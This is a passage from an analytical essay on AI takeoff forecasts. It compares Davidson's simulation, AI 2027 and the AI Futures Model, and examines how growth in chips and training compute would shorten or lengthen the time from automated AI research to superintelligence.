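If AI automation then made takeoff 2.5 times as fast, as in Davidson's simulation, it would last four years at the original rate and about a year and a half at the updated one. Outdated inputs therefore made the 2023 estimate considerably longer. The last row is optimistic, because software progress would probably slow if researchers got no new chips for experiments.

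In the rerun, the new growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040, the date in the interactive model's central scenario, to late 2034. The rerun also cut the training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, on the assumption that AI in late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Both changes together moved the date to late 2028. The change in the training requirement is less certain, because nobody had measured the 2.5%.

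The rerun has no headline figure for the length of takeoff. But in its central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028. Going from 20% to full automation therefore takes about two years, compared with Davidson's median of 4.3 years for research tasks. The comparison is rough, because the scenario came from a separate spreadsheet that left out AI's help with research until the final year. In that spreadsheet, growth in physical compute also slows from about fourfold to 2.5-fold a year by 2030, as training runs become too expensive.

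The updated simulation also shows how strong Davidson's hardware feedback can become. In the two years around full automation, software improves by 6 to 7 OOMs and FLOP per dollar by about 4 OOMs, or roughly 10,000-fold. Hardware progress that fast is hard to believe, even with AI designing the chips. The simulation allows a year for a new design to reach production, but that seems far too short for a series of changes this large.

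Growth in physical compute may not continue at the rate used in the rerun. Epoch AI estimated that training compute had been growing about 4.2-fold a year because companies were using more and faster chips and training for longer. Longer runs had provided about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI argued that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expected the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. Companies would then need to add chips faster to keep up the same pace.

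A short takeoff makes this problem worse, because a company can't spend nine months training each new model if the whole takeoff lasts a year. A one-month training run would use almost one order of magnitude less compute than a nine-month run on the same chips.

### Why fixed chips make AI 2027's takeoff slower

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, the chips available for training and experiments stay at the level the company had when it trained the superhuman coder. No later AI can use more training compute than the superhuman coder did. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they lacked time to model growth in training and experiment compute, and that some growth in hardware would make a takeoff within a year even more likely.

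Their own estimates give a rough idea of how much growth in experiment compute would matter. They guessed that a tenth of the compute would slow research to 40% of its usual pace. If the same relation holds in reverse, ten times the compute would make research 2.5 times as fast. A takeoff that needs T years on fixed chips then needs

ln(1 + kT) / k years, where k = 0.4 × ln(g)

and g is how many times the company's chips multiply each year.

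| Takeoff on fixed chips | With chips growing 1.5-fold a year | With chips growing 3.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 5 years | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 30 years | 11 years | 5.6 years |
| 100 years | 18 years | 8 years |

Growth in the number of chips shortens the median takeoff of thirteen months only slightly, because that takeoff ends before many new chips arrive. But it shortens a takeoff that would have taken a century to less than two decades. The assumption of fixed chips therefore contributes heavily to the forecast's slow outcomes, because when software progress stalls in those runs, nothing else can move AI forward.

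The right-hand column is too optimistic for the slowest cases. Nobody could keep multiplying their chips by 3.4 every year for eight years, which would give them nearly 18,000 times as many. Extra chips may also help less than the formula assumes. In the Slack poll behind the 40% figure, the median respondent said ten times the compute would make their work only 1.18 times as fast, though research at leading AI companies depends more on compute. But the formula also leaves out larger training runs, which would directly make AI more capable.

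### Chips in the AI 2027 story

In the story, unlike in the takeoff forecast, the leading company's computing power keeps growing. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with more efficient chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. The leading company would also get a larger share of the total, so its supply would grow 3.4-fold a year and reach 40 times its December 2024 level by December 2027.

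At that rate, the company's computing power grows about 2.5-fold, or 0.4 OOMs, in the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence in the story's racing ending. Davidson and Houlden's conversion put the whole distance between those two milestones at about 10 OOMs. More chips would also speed up experiments, but nearly all of the progress in the story still has to come from software.

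Dean expected automated chip research to make little difference by then, because the company would direct most of its automated research elsewhere and further gains in chip efficiency were becoming harder. With AI's help, the average AI chip made in 2027 would be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100 for its size, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. Most of the extra gain would come from chips specialised for running AI.

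So far, computing power has grown faster than Dean projected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, a 4.4-fold increase. The world's total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A single year doesn't establish a trend, but these figures don't suggest that AI 2027 overestimated the growth in chips.

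Dean expected growth in the number of chips to slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, because of limits on the production of silicon wafers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws heavily on Dean's work, predicts that growth in the world's AI computing power will fall from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print circuits onto chips. A takeoff that starts in the 2030s might therefore get less help from new hardware than one that starts in 2027.

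### How the newer model adds chips

The AI Futures Model, the successor to AI 2027's forecast, includes a projection of the leading company's computing power. In the model, the company divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. More training compute raises effective compute directly, and more experiment compute speeds up software research. Projected compute growth can slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment and energy.

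Growth in computing power makes very slow takeoffs less likely. Even if research taste improves too slowly for software progress to accelerate, the company can still train larger models and run more experiments each year.

The new model also gives a lower probability to very fast takeoffs. After a brief investigation, the AI Futures Project attributed the changes at both the fast and slow ends to growth in compute. That doesn't fully explain the lower probability of very fast takeoffs, because extra chips can't slow research down. The group says the main reason is its new method of estimating how quickly research taste improves. Attributing part of past software progress to growth in compute may also reduce the expected benefit of adding AI researchers.

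Slower growth in compute can also lengthen takeoffs that start later. A reader changed how quickly coding ability improves, an input that mainly affects when automated coding arrives, and found that the time from automated coding to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers tested several ways of delaying automated coding until around 2040, and all of them gave takeoffs of about four years. He thought the main reason was that compute grows more slowly by then.

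The model still leaves out AI's effect on the supply of chips, so its projection of computing power doesn't rise when AI gets better at designing chips, running factories or expanding the economy. This is one reason Lifland adjusted the model's results towards faster takeoffs. He thought hardware would respond more slowly than software but might still make a substantial difference within a year.

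His adjustments fit that reasoning, since he raised the chance of a takeoff within one year by only four percentage points but within three years by 17. He expected faster hardware growth to matter most when research taste alone can't keep progress accelerating. The AI Futures Project likewise thought that, without this feedback, its model underestimated the chance of a takeoff in under ten years.
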